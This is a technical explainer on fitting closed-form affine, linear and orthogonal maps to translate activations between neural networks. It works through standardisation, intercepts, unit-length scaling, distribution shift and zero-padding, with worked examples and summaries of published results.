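# Translating activations between neural networks with closed-form affine maps: centering, scaling and outliers

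## What it means to translate activations between networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a likely next word, through a series of numerical steps called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The space of all such lists is the layer's activation space. If the layer produces 768 numbers, the space has 768 dimensions and each input corresponds to one point in it. Inputs with similar content usually land near each other, so researchers treat these points as the network's internal representation of its inputs.

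Translating activations means using a source network's activations on an input to compute a target network's activations on the same input. If the translation is good enough, a classifier built on the target's activations can run on the source's translated activations without retraining. Researchers also use translation to study how similar two networks' internal representations are and, more recently, to take a direction that steers one language model's output and transfer it to another model.

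Reusing part of a network in this way requires cutting it in two at a chosen layer. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues call the part from the input to the activation vector the representation map, and the part from the activation vector to the output the task map. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), uses the more common terms encoder and decoder. The decoder may be only the last step of an image classifier, which converts features into class scores, while in a language model it may be all the later layers. Stitching means running the source's encoder, translating the activation vector, and feeding the result to the target's decoder.

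### Why the coordinates disagree

Two networks can do the same job equally well and still produce unrelated activations for the same photograph. The simplest example starts with one network and swaps two neurons in a middle layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections. The output stays the same for every input, but two entries of the activation vector change places. Many networks also use ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, doubling everything that enters a neuron and halving the weights that leave it doesn't change the output either. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studies such changes, which alter a network's hidden representations but not its function.

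Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so chance decides which of many equivalent arrangements a network ends up with. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. This one used two numbers, so its activations can be plotted as points on a page. The distances between points were nearly the same in every run, but each run's cloud of points was at a different angle. They credit Olah, who described the effect in a 2015 blog post, with first noticing it.

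In a higher-dimensional example from the thesis, Maiorca trained a larger autoencoder five times and plotted each network's latent space in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points spread most. Computing these directions separately for each space produced five nearly identical plots, but reusing the first network's directions for the other four produced jumbled ones.

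Two independently trained networks might represent the same inputs in ways that no simple map can reconcile. Their activations often differ in size as well, with 512 numbers per input in one network and 2,048 in the other. Whether a simple map is enough has to be tested, and the result can vary between pairs of networks.

### Anchor pairs and three families of maps

Fitting the map requires anchor pairs. Each pair consists of the source network's and the target network's activation vectors for the same input, or for two inputs with the same meaning. For example, the same picture can go through two image networks, or a photograph can go through an image network and its caption through a language model. Moschella and colleagues used Amazon reviews in two languages, and call such matched examples parallel anchors. One fits the map on K anchor pairs and then applies it to other inputs, so testing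 it requires inputs outside the anchor set.

The maps in use come from three nested families. Picture the source's activations as a cloud of points, in a space of d dimensions:

| Family | Formula | What it can do to the cloud | Free numbers when d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | x → Rx, with RᵀR = I | Turn it rigidly about the origin, or mirror it; all lengths and angles survive | 294,528 |
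| Linear | x → Tx | Also stretch, shear or flatten it, with the origin fixed | 589,824 |
| Affine | x → Tx + b | Also slide it somewhere else | 590,592 |

Every orthogonal map is linear and every linear map is affine. A larger family therefore always fits the anchors at least as well as a smaller one, but it can also fit more of the chance patterns in them.

### From word lists to whole networks

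The idea started with work on bilingual dictionaries by Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. They used word embeddings, which give each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it in text, and noticed that the vectors for the numbers one to five formed similar patterns in English and Spanish. They then took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with their translations, fitted a linear map by gradient descent (many small corrections, each reducing the error a little), and tested it on the next 1,000 words. From English to Spanish, the word nearest the translated vector was correct 33% of the time, and the correct word was among the nearest five 51% of the time. Embeddings trained on several billion words raised those figures to 53% and 75%. The two spaces could have different dimensions, and on the smaller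 corpora, English vectors of 800 dimensions and Spanish vectors of 200 worked best.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, noted that the earlier method chose its matrix by squared distance but looked up translations by angle, which ignores length. They scaled every word vector to length one and required the map to be orthogonal, so that translated vectors would keep that length. The share of words whose first translation was correct rose from 30% to 39% with 300 dimensions in both languages, and from 21% to 41% with 700. Because the comparison changes both the vectors and the map, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from making the map orthogonal. However, the unconstrained map got worse as the dimension grew and the orthogonal one did not, which suggests that the constraint may have helped.

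Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, AlexNet, with a trainable linear layer between them. Without the linear layer, the combined network mislabelled more than 99% of images. With it, joining the networks at the fourth convolutional layer gave an error of 46%, compared with 43% for AlexNet itself. When the first layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error was 54% at the same layer and 65% one layer deeper, evidently because that network's later layers were more specialised for its own task.

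In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) measured how well two networks can be stitched together. Their stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the target network on its own. For two networks of the same architecture, one trained with labels and the other without, the penalty was at most about 5 percentage points. To check whether the stitching layer had learned the task by itself, they also stitched in an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was then high, especially at deep layers.

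All of these stitching layers learned from the decoder's errors on the final task. Csiszárik and colleagues call this task-loss matching and compare it with direct matching, which uses only the two sets of activation vectors and picks the map that brings them closest. Direct matching needs no gradient descent, because the best linear or orthogonal map has an exact formula. On pairs of image networks that differed only in their random initialization, direct matching worked at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several where task-loss matching still succeeded.

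That result counts against closed-form maps only if high accuracy in a stitched network means that the translation is faithful. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found reason to doubt this in *Model Stitching*. In small image networks, trained stitches reached high accuracy even when they fed activations from a late layer of the source into a much earlier layer of the target. The researchers suspect that such a stitch produces activations that differ from those that normally occur at the target layer but happen to give similar answers.

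Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues describe each input by its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to each of the K anchors, giving a new vector of K numbers. Rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling a space does not change these numbers, so two networks that differ only in those ways produce the same relative vectors. Shifting the space does change them, so the method relies on activations being roughly centred. In a test on about 20,000 words shared by two English embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, the two original vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, while the two relative vectors, computed with 300 anchors, averaged 0.86. A word's closest match in the other space was usually the word itself, so the high average was not simply a result of all the relative vectors being alike.

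Relative vectors need a decoder trained on them, which rules out existing decoders. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, avoided this problem by using the same kind of anchors to fit a map directly from source to target. They used the algebra of direct matching but extended it to networks with different architectures and even different kinds of data, so that an image classifier could run on translated text. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, treats relative vectors and direct translation as two ways to reach the same goal. Maiorca's thesis restates the direct method and words some claims more carefully. It puts the losses in accuracy, which the 2023 paper called negligible, at up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

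Work from November 2026 applies such maps to steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits an affine map between the activations of two language models on neutral sentences. Translating a direction requires only the map's matrix, because the constant cancels when one subtracts the translated starting point from the translated end point. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts, tests it on held-out concepts, and compares it with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large matrix entries.

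### The steps of direct translation

The procedure of Maiorca and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Collect K anchor pairs by running the source and target encoders on matched inputs.
2. If the two spaces differ in dimension, add zeros to the end of the shorter vectors.
3. Standardise each feature in each space: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the anchors alone.
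4. Fit a map from the standardised source anchors to the standardised target anchors.
5. For a new input, run the source encoder, pad and standardise the result with the source's anchor statistics, and apply the map.
6. Undo the target's standardisation by multiplying each feature by the target's standard deviation and adding the target's mean. Discard any padding.
7. Feed the vector to the target's decoder, which stays exactly as it was.

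Step 4 has four variants. "Affine" includes a constant and is fitted by gradient descent, though this isn't necessary because the least-squares affine map also has an exact formula. "Linear" drops the constant and uses least squares. "L-ortho" replaces the least-squares matrix with an orthogonal one obtained from its singular value decomposition, much as Xing and colleagues did. "Ortho" solves directly for the best orthogonal map.

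The labels describe only step 4. Steps 3 and 6 shift and rescale the features, so the whole chain is affine in the original coordinates for every variant. When the "ortho" variant works well, the two standardised spaces are close to rotations of each other. The raw spaces may not be, because standardising stretches each feature by a different amount.

### How to tell whether a translation is accurate

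Here, y is the target's true activation vector and ŷ is the translated one. Four measures of translation quality are in common use, and they can disagree badly.

Cosine similarity, y·ŷ / (‖y‖‖ŷ‖), compares directions and ignores lengths. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Squared error, ‖y − ŷ‖² averaged over inputs, counts every kind of deviation, but its size depends on the units of the space: an error of 0.05 may be tiny in one network and ruinous in another. R² repairs this by comparing the error with the spread of the target's activations around their mean ȳ:

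R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect translation has an R² of 1, predicting the mean ȳ for every input gives 0, and anything worse is negative. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports R² on held-out text, which is more informative because a flexible map can score close to 1 on the anchors used to fit it and still fail elsewhere.

Cosine similarity and R² can give very different results, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose the target's activations average to zero and every translated vector has the right direction but twice the right length. Cosine similarity is then 1, but R² is 0. Now suppose the target's vectors all share one large component. A map that returns the mean for every input then has a cosine similarity near 1, but its R² is again 0. A high cosine similarity therefore needs to be reported with a second metric, or at least with the score of such a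 constant map. R² also has a weakness when it is pooled over all features, as above, because the few features that vary most can determine the result.

The fourth measure is the decoder's performance on translated inputs, such as its classification accuracy or the quality of the images it rebuilds. This is what a user of the stitched network cares about, and it doesn't count errors to which the decoder is insensitive. In the digit experiments of Maiorca and colleagues, the affine map reached a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the true activations and the l-ortho map only 0.79, but the rebuilt images had the same squared error, 0.02. Without translation, the error was 0.14. A map with a smaller activation error can also perform worse. Lenc and Vedaldi found this in deeper layers when they compared the classifications produced by maps fitted to undo a vertical flip of the image.

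Decoder scores also need reference points. Maiorca and colleagues use the decoder's score on its own encoder's vectors as the upper reference and its score on untranslated source vectors as the lower one. Translated vectors can score above the upper reference. Some of their image classifiers did better on translated text than on the images they had learned from, because the text encoder was stronger than the image encoder.

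## Centering and scaling features on the anchor set

Networks differ greatly in the size of their activations. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) measured the average length of the vectors that six language models assign to tokens (words and word pieces). The averages ranged from 1.03 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 for Gemma-2-2B, a 78-fold difference. An orthogonal map can't rescale or shift activations, so standard scaling removes differences in size and position before the fit.

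### The whole map in one formula

Let μ_X and μ_Y be the means of the source and target anchors. S_X is a diagonal matrix: it has the standard deviations of the source features along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. S_Y is the same for the target. Multiplying a vector by S_X⁻¹ divides each feature by its own standard deviation. If R is the matrix fitted to the standardised anchors, a new source vector x goes through three operations:

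u = S_X⁻¹ (x − μ_X)  (standardise with the source's statistics)

v = R u  (apply the fitted matrix)

ŷ = μ_Y + S_Y v  (undo the target's standardisation)

Substituting each line into the next gives

ŷ = μ_Y + S_Y R S_X⁻¹ (x − μ_X)

Multiplying this out gives ŷ = Ax + b, with A = S_Y R S_X⁻¹ and b = μ_Y − Aμ_X. The map is therefore affine whichever family R comes from, so one can compute A and b once and skip the intermediate steps. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) did this for maps between image features of the same galaxies in two sky surveys, with a ridge matrix as R. The resulting A and b reproduced the output of the step-by-step software to within 0.000035.

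Even when R is a rotation, A usually isn't. A is orthogonal only if AᵀA = I, and here

AᵀA = S_X⁻¹ Rᵀ S_Y² R S_X⁻¹

This equals I only if RᵀS_Y R = S_X, meaning the target's spreads, rotated back into the source space, exactly match the source's. If RᵀS_Y R = cS_X, then A is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling by c, which preserves angles but not lengths. Otherwise, A stretches some directions more than others, which changes angles as well.

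Leaving out both S matrices gives ŷ = μ_Y + R(x − μ_X), a rigid motion. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses this map to move activations for claims in other languages towards those for the same claims in English. The map preserves distances, and because it has an inverse, it also keeps all the information an activation vector holds about whether a claim is true. The map with per-feature scaling does not preserve distances, but it keeps the same information provided R has an inverse and no standard deviation is zero.

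### A worked example with four anchors

An example with four anchor pairs in two dimensions is enough to show every step. The source anchors have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations √2 ≈ 1.41 and √½ ≈ 0.71. The target anchors have mean (5, 5) and standard deviations √50 ≈ 7.07 and √200 ≈ 14.14.

| Source anchor | Standardised | Target anchor | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (5, 25) | (0, 1.41) |
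| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−5, 5) | (−1.41, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (5, −15) | (0, −1.41) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (15, 5) | (1.41, 0) |

These standard deviations use K = 4 as the divisor. Using K − 1 instead would multiply the standard deviations in both spaces by the same factor, which cancels in A.

In the standardised columns, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes each source anchor exactly onto its partner. So R sends (u₁, u₂) to (−u₂, u₁), and the new point (1, 1) travels as follows:

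1. Subtracting the source mean changes nothing, and dividing by the source's standard deviations gives (0.71, 1.41).
2. The quarter turn gives (−1.41, 0.71).
3. Multiplying by the target's standard deviations gives (−10, 10).
4. Adding the target mean gives (−5, 15).

Centering and rotating without scaling gives the same quarter turn but maps (1, 1) to (4, 6). The anchors also land far from their targets, with (2, 0) going to (5, 7) instead of (5, 25).

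The composite matrix here sends (x₁, x₂) to (−10x₂, 10x₁), which is ten times a rotation. It preserves angles because R happens to map the wider source feature onto the wider target feature, and in both spaces the wider feature has twice the spread of the other. Changing the first target anchor to (5, 15) and the third to (5, −5) removes this coincidence. The standardised anchors and R stay the same, but the composite matrix now sends (x₁, x₂) to (−10x₂, 5x₁). It maps the perpendicular source directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (−10, 5) and (10, 5), which are about 127° apart.

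In real networks the distortion can be large. Hoy and colleagues compared each of their 16 maps with the closest matrix that only rotates, reflects and enlarges uniformly, and the difference was 88% to 91% of the map's own size. Some of that distortion was already present before they undid the scaling, because they fitted ridge matrices rather than rotations.

### Why the best intercept is zero

Centering also settles whether the fit needs a constant term. For a matrix T and a constant b, the total squared error on the anchors is

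E(T, b) = Σ ‖yᵢ − Txᵢ − b‖²

For any fixed T, the least-squares error is smallest when b is the average of yᵢ − Txᵢ, which is ȳ − Tx̄. Centering makes both x̄ and ȳ zero, so the best b is zero for every T. Affine and linear least squares therefore have the same optimum on centered anchors, and adding an intercept cannot lower the error.

The argument holds for any kind of matrix T. For rotations, centering followed by orthogonal Procrustes gives the best rigid motion. The argument also covers ridge regression, as long as the penalty applies to T and not to b. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that with centered features, the ridge intercept is the mean of the targets, whatever the slopes and the penalty strength. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that b is left out of the penalty because otherwise adding the same amount to every target would not simply shift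 the predictions by that amount.

Maiorca and colleagues' "affine" and "linear" variants therefore have the same minimum after standard scaling, so any gap between their scores comes from how each was fitted, not from the linear variant's lack of a constant term.

Skipping the centering step damages a linear fit. In the four-anchor example, least squares on the raw vectors without an intercept still finds the right matrix, because the source anchors average to zero. But every prediction is off by (5, 5). For example, (1, 1) goes to (−10, 10).

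An intercept can in principle account for a nonzero mean, but gradient descent may stop before the intercept has moved far enough. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model, to predict the logarithm of each word's frequency. These targets averaged −6.93, but the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps was only 1.46, too little for the intercept to reach that value. With centred targets, the probes reached a correlation of 0.93 on held-out text and an R² of 0.83. With uncentred targets, the correlation was still 0.91, but R² fell to −2.99 because the predictions rose and fell with the true values but were off by a nearly constant amount.

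### Which fits depend on feature scaling

Dividing features by their standard deviations does not change an ordinary least squares fit, provided the anchors determine the map uniquely. That requires the centred source anchors to vary in all d directions (full rank), which takes at least d + 1 anchors.

The proof treats the two spaces separately. On the source side, applying a matrix T′ to the scaled vectors S_X⁻¹x gives the same predictions as applying T = T′S_X⁻¹ to the raw vectors x. Because S_X is invertible, every T corresponds to exactly one T′. Both fits therefore optimize the same criterion over the same set of predictions, and they give the same result. On the target side, dividing feature j by its standard deviation divides its squared error by its variance. Each row of T predicts one target feature and affects only that feature's error, so reweighting the errors leaves the best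 row unchanged. Undoing the scaling then restores the original predictions.

Ridge regression chooses from the same set of maps but penalises large matrix entries, and the size of those entries depends on the features' units. Applying ridge to scaled source features is equivalent to applying it to the raw features with the penalty λ Σ s_k² T_jk², where s_k is the standard deviation of source feature k. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) describes standardising as equivalent to multiplying each feature's penalty by that feature's variance. Without scaling, a source feature that varies little needs a large coefficient to have any influence, and ridge penalises that coefficient heavily. Scaling the source features removes this disadvantage. Scaling the target features doesn't affect ridge predictions if λ is the same for all of them, because the error and the penalty for each target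 feature change by the same factor.

Whether standardising features helps depends on the data. *Better prediction by use of co-data* reports no consensus among statisticians. Scaling makes a single penalty fairer, but it can also discard useful signal and cause instability in features with very small variance. In one of the paper's classification problems, with 40,000 features, ridge had an AUC of 0.86 with standardised features and 0.76 without (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). Sorting the features by variance into eight groups and estimating a separate penalty for each group from the data raised the AUC to 0.91.

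A weaker remedy adjusts only the overall strength of the penalty. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) sets λ to 1% of the average eigenvalue of the source's Gram matrix, which measures how much the source varies in total. The predictions then stay the same if every source feature is multiplied by ten, but they still change if only one feature is.

With too few anchors, many matrices fit the anchors perfectly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest entries. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) describes it as the limit of ridge as the penalty goes to zero. Like ridge, it depends on the source's units. Suppose the two anchors are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with targets 10 and −10. On the raw features, the minimum-norm coefficients are 4 and 2. The features' standard deviations are 2 and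 1, so the scaled anchors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the minimum-norm coefficients for these, converted back to raw units, are 2.5 and 5. Both solutions fit the anchors exactly, but for the new point (2, −1) the first predicts 6 and the second predicts 0.

Orthogonal Procrustes is sensitive to the scaling of both source and target features. A rotation combined with a stretch of the features is generally no longer a rotation, so scaling changes which maps are available. In the earlier four-anchor example, the prediction for (1, 1) was (−5, 15) with scaling and (4, 6) without.

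All of this assumes that S_X⁻¹ exists, and it doesn't if some feature has the same value on every anchor. Heat, a Python library, leaves nearly constant features unscaled. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), which predicts activations from known properties of the input, replaces any standard deviation below 0.00000001 with that number. If a feature that was constant on the anchors then changes by 0.01 on a new input, its scaled value is a million. This doesn't affect the ridge regression in that paper, because ridge gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that never varied on the fitting data. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so it would carry the large value into the output, and leaving the feature unscaled is safer there. Extreme anchors can also distort the means and standard deviations, and using medians and other resistant statistics instead can limit the distortion.

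### Scaling each vector to unit length

The main alternative to standard scaling divides each vector by its own length, so every vector has length one. For example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0), and later steps can't recover the difference. Because the scaling factor depends on the input, unlike in standard scaling, the map as a whole is no longer affine, and the proof that scaling leaves least squares unchanged doesn't apply.

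Centering still matters when vectors are divided by their length, because vectors that share a large common component stay bunched together on one side of the sphere. In *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) therefore center the vectors before dividing by length, then use the anchors to restore the target's average position and length. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared raw features with features that were centered and rescaled to unit length, using samples of 1,000 items from the image collection COCO. Alignment was higher after centering for every pair of models.

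The 2024 experiments also show how much a common component can inflate a similarity score. Maiorca and colleagues translated sentence vectors from Spanish, French and Japanese encoders into the space of an English one, and the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true English vectors. But the English vectors of different sentences already had an average similarity of 0.93 with each other.

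Maiorca and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling for direct translation on nine classification tasks, with linear classifiers as decoders. Each cell below gives the average accuracy with standard scaling, then with scaling to unit length.

| Dataset | Affine | Linear | L-ortho | Ortho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse (images) | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.79 |
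| CIFAR-100, fine (images) | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| MNIST (images) | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.61 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| TREC (text) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| AG News (text) | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
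| IMDB (text) | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.59 |

The affine and ortho fits change by at most 0.06. The linear fit loses 0.30 on TREC (questions sorted by type) and 0.28 on MNIST (handwritten digits). The l-ortho fit gains 0.17 on TREC.

The 2023 paper attributed these results to text encoders relying more on the lengths of their vectors, and cited earlier work by Oyama and colleagues that linked the length of a word's vector to the word's frequency. The table doesn't support that explanation well, since MNIST contains images and its loss is nearly as large as TREC's. In the 2026 thesis, Maiorca instead attributed the results to the method, because the linear fit relies on length more than the other fits do. The thesis mentions the link with word frequency only as a remark on the text datasets.

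Even the revised reading may be too strong. With small neural networks as decoders, the linear fit lost only 0.10 on TREC and 0.07 on MNIST, and it gained 0.04 on the coarse version of CIFAR-100. The linear and l-ortho column headings may also have been swapped in the unit-length tables, which would explain why the l-ortho scores with unit length match the linear scores with standard scaling to within 0.01 on all nine datasets. With small neural networks, the same two columns agree to within 0.02 on eight of the nine. If the headings were swapped, the linear fit would hardly depend on length, and l-ortho would lose 0.13 on TREC and 0.20 on MNIST. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions such a mix-up, and the match could be a coincidence, but the large linear losses need a rerun before anyone builds on them. This doubt doesn't affect the affine and ortho results.

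### When a decoder tolerates the wrong length

Unit-length scaling can only work if the decoder gives the same answer for a vector of the wrong length. For some classifiers this is a matter of algebra. The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, s = Wx + c, where c is a bias term, a fixed amount added to each score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score wins. Multiplying x by a positive number α gives

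s = αWx + c

If c is zero, every score is multiplied by the same positive factor α, so their order stays the same. This changes the classifier's confidence, as changing the softmax temperature would, but not the class it picks. The same holds when α differs between inputs, as it does when each vector is rescaled to the same length.

With a bias term, rescaling x can change the predicted class. Suppose Wx = (3, 1) and c = (0, 1.5). The scores are (3, 2.5), so the first class wins. Halving x changes the scores to (1.5, 2), so the second class wins. When x is too short, the bias determines the class, while for very long x it has little effect. The 2023 paper presented scale invariance as following from the way such classifiers work, even though its formula included a bias. Maiorca adds in the thesis that the argument holds strictly only without a bias.

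Many real decoders have biases, so the effect of rescaling their inputs has to be measured. Maiorca and colleagues set all the vectors at one layer of the language model RoBERTa to a chosen length and measured the accuracy of a classifier on the model's final features. With the vectors left unchanged, the accuracy was 0.92. The difference from this baseline became negligible once the chosen length was above some threshold. They suspect that this is partly because normalisation layers rescale each vector to a standard size, which cancels a common factor.

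A second test used small networks without normalisation layers, so that explanation could not apply. The networks were trained to classify CIFAR-100 images from the features of the image encoder CLIP. Those with ReLU or tanh between their layers kept their accuracy at almost any positive vector length. For ReLU, this is partly because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α, so only the biases stop the output from scaling with the input. Networks that used a cosine instead worked well at the average length of the training vectors and at certain other lengths, but poorly in between. The cosine rises and falls as its input grows, so stretching a vector can reverse a neuron's response.

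Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which class scores highest, but a change of scale can alter the image a decoder rebuilds. One solution is to build the normalisation into the decoder. Maiorca and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoders first scale every input to unit length. With orthogonal translation, reconstruction errors on four image datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 for these decoders and from 0.02 to 0.06 for ordinary ones.

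Another solution is to take a typical length from the target. In the 2024 paper, each image encoder's vector lengths clustered around a single value with few outliers, so giving every translated vector the average length introduces only a modest error. For steering, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* similarly keeps only the direction of a translated vector and sets the steering strength based on typical activation lengths in the receiving model.

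### When new data have a different mean from the anchors

The composite formula subtracts the mean of the anchors, and new inputs may have a different one. Let μ′_X and μ′_Y be the source and target means of the new data. The average error of the translation, counted as the true vector minus the translated one, is then

e = (μ′_Y − μ_Y) − A(μ′_X − μ_X)

A shift in the data is harmless if the map translates it correctly, because the mapped source shift and the target shift then cancel in the error. It causes errors when the anchors didn't vary in the direction of the shift. If all the anchors are daytime photographs, they provide little information about how either network represents darkness, and the translations of night photographs can share a large error.

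How much a constant error matters depends on how the translated vectors are used. It cancels in differences between vectors and doesn't change correlations. In a linear classifier, it subtracts We from every input's scores, which favours the same classes each time. It affects R² most directly. For a single target feature, an offset of one standard deviation lowers R² by 1, and an offset of two lowers it by 4. The fall from 0.83 to −2.99 in the word-frequency probes corresponds to an offset of about two standard deviations.

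Removing the constant b from a fitted map may hardly change nearest neighbours. Hoy and colleagues removed it from their maps and checked how well each translated galaxy's neighbours still matched its neighbours in the target space. The median map kept 99% of the improvement from translation, and the worst kept 92%.

Recomputing the means on the new data can erase real content. Suppose a batch of new inputs averages (1, 1) in the four-anchor example. With the anchor means, the translated batch correctly averages (−5, 15). With recomputed means, it averages (5, 5), the centre of the target anchors, whatever the inputs were. A batch of only cat photographs would lose most of what distinguishes cats from the average picture. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* computes all means and scales on the fitting data and keeps them fixed for the test data, which is safer. Recentering makes sense only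 if the new batch has the same mix of content as the anchors and the shift comes from something irrelevant, such as a change in how the images were prepared.

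## Matching spaces of different size by zero-padding

The text encoders that Maiorca and colleagues tested all produce vectors of 768 numbers, but one of their image encoders produces 384 and another 1,280. Least squares works without adjustment when the sizes differ, because its matrix T has one row per target feature and one column per source feature, and the two counts need not be equal. Mikolov and colleagues used such a matrix to map between word vectors of different sizes.

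A rotation can only map between spaces of the same size. A rotation matrix R and its inverse both preserve lengths, so RᵀR = I and RRᵀ = I must both hold. A matrix with more rows than columns can satisfy only the first equation, and one with more columns than rows can satisfy only the second. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) therefore restricts this kind of alignment to networks with equal numbers of neurons.

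Zero-padding appends zeros to the shorter vectors so that both spaces have the same dimension. Maiorca and colleagues took this step from *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to measure distances between networks. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads the vectors of several networks to the dimension of the largest, then rotates them all into one shared space.

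Below, x and y are standardised source and target vectors, and M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ is a matrix with d_Y rows and d_X columns. Each entry of M sums the product of one target feature and one source feature over the anchors. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ pairs directions in the target space (the columns of U) with directions in the source space (the columns of V). The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly each pair varies together. The thin version keeps only as many pairs as the smaller space has dimensions. For spaces of equal size, the best rotation is UVᵀ, as derived in the next section.

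### When the source is smaller

Suppose the source has fewer dimensions, so each x becomes (x, 0). Let Q be a square orthogonal matrix of the target's size, and split its columns into Q₁, the first d_X of them, and Q₂, the rest. The columns in Q₂ only ever multiply zeros, so

Q(x, 0) = Q₁x

The padded fit therefore minimises Σ‖y − Q₁x‖² over all matrices Q₁ with orthonormal columns (of length one and at right angles to each other). Because Q₁ᵀQ₁ = I, Q₁ maps the source cloud into the larger space without changing any lengths or angles.

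Padding M adds columns of zeros, which add no nonzero singular values. So Q₁ = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the thin singular value decomposition of the unpadded M. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026) derives this rectangular formula directly. It gives the same translations without requiring the larger square matrix.

A 2-to-3 example shows the pieces. Let the two source features be uncorrelated, and let the target's features be x₁, x₂ and a second copy of x₂. Dividing M by the number of anchors gives the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). These are already perpendicular, so UVᵀ simply rescales each to length one:

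| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 (multiplies the padding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target feature 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Target feature 3 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Reversing the signs in the third column gives another valid rotation with the same translations. If the spaces differ by several dimensions, the extra columns can be any orthonormal set perpendicular to the others.

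The point (1, 2) goes to (1, 1.41, 1.41), which has the same length, √5 ≈ 2.24. The correct target vector is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and least squares would find it exactly. Rotating into a larger space generally causes this shortfall, because after standard scaling the average squared length of the anchors equals the number of features. A rotation from 384 dimensions to 768 therefore produces vectors whose typical length is 71% of the target's. These shorter vectors may work well enough for a classifier but may not for an image decoder. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) avoids the mismatch in overall size by dividing each network's whole activation matrix by its norm, instead of scaling each feature.

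A linear map from a d_X-dimensional source space can only reach a subspace of at most d_X dimensions in the target space, so it cannot predict any target variation outside that subspace.

### When the source is larger

When the source space is larger than the target space, we append zeros to the target vectors instead, so each y becomes (y, 0). The rotation Q now has the source's size. Its first d_Y rows, Q₁, produce the translation, and its remaining rows, Q₂, produce extra coordinates, which we discard. Source vectors that differ only in the directions spanned by Q₂'s rows therefore get the same translation.

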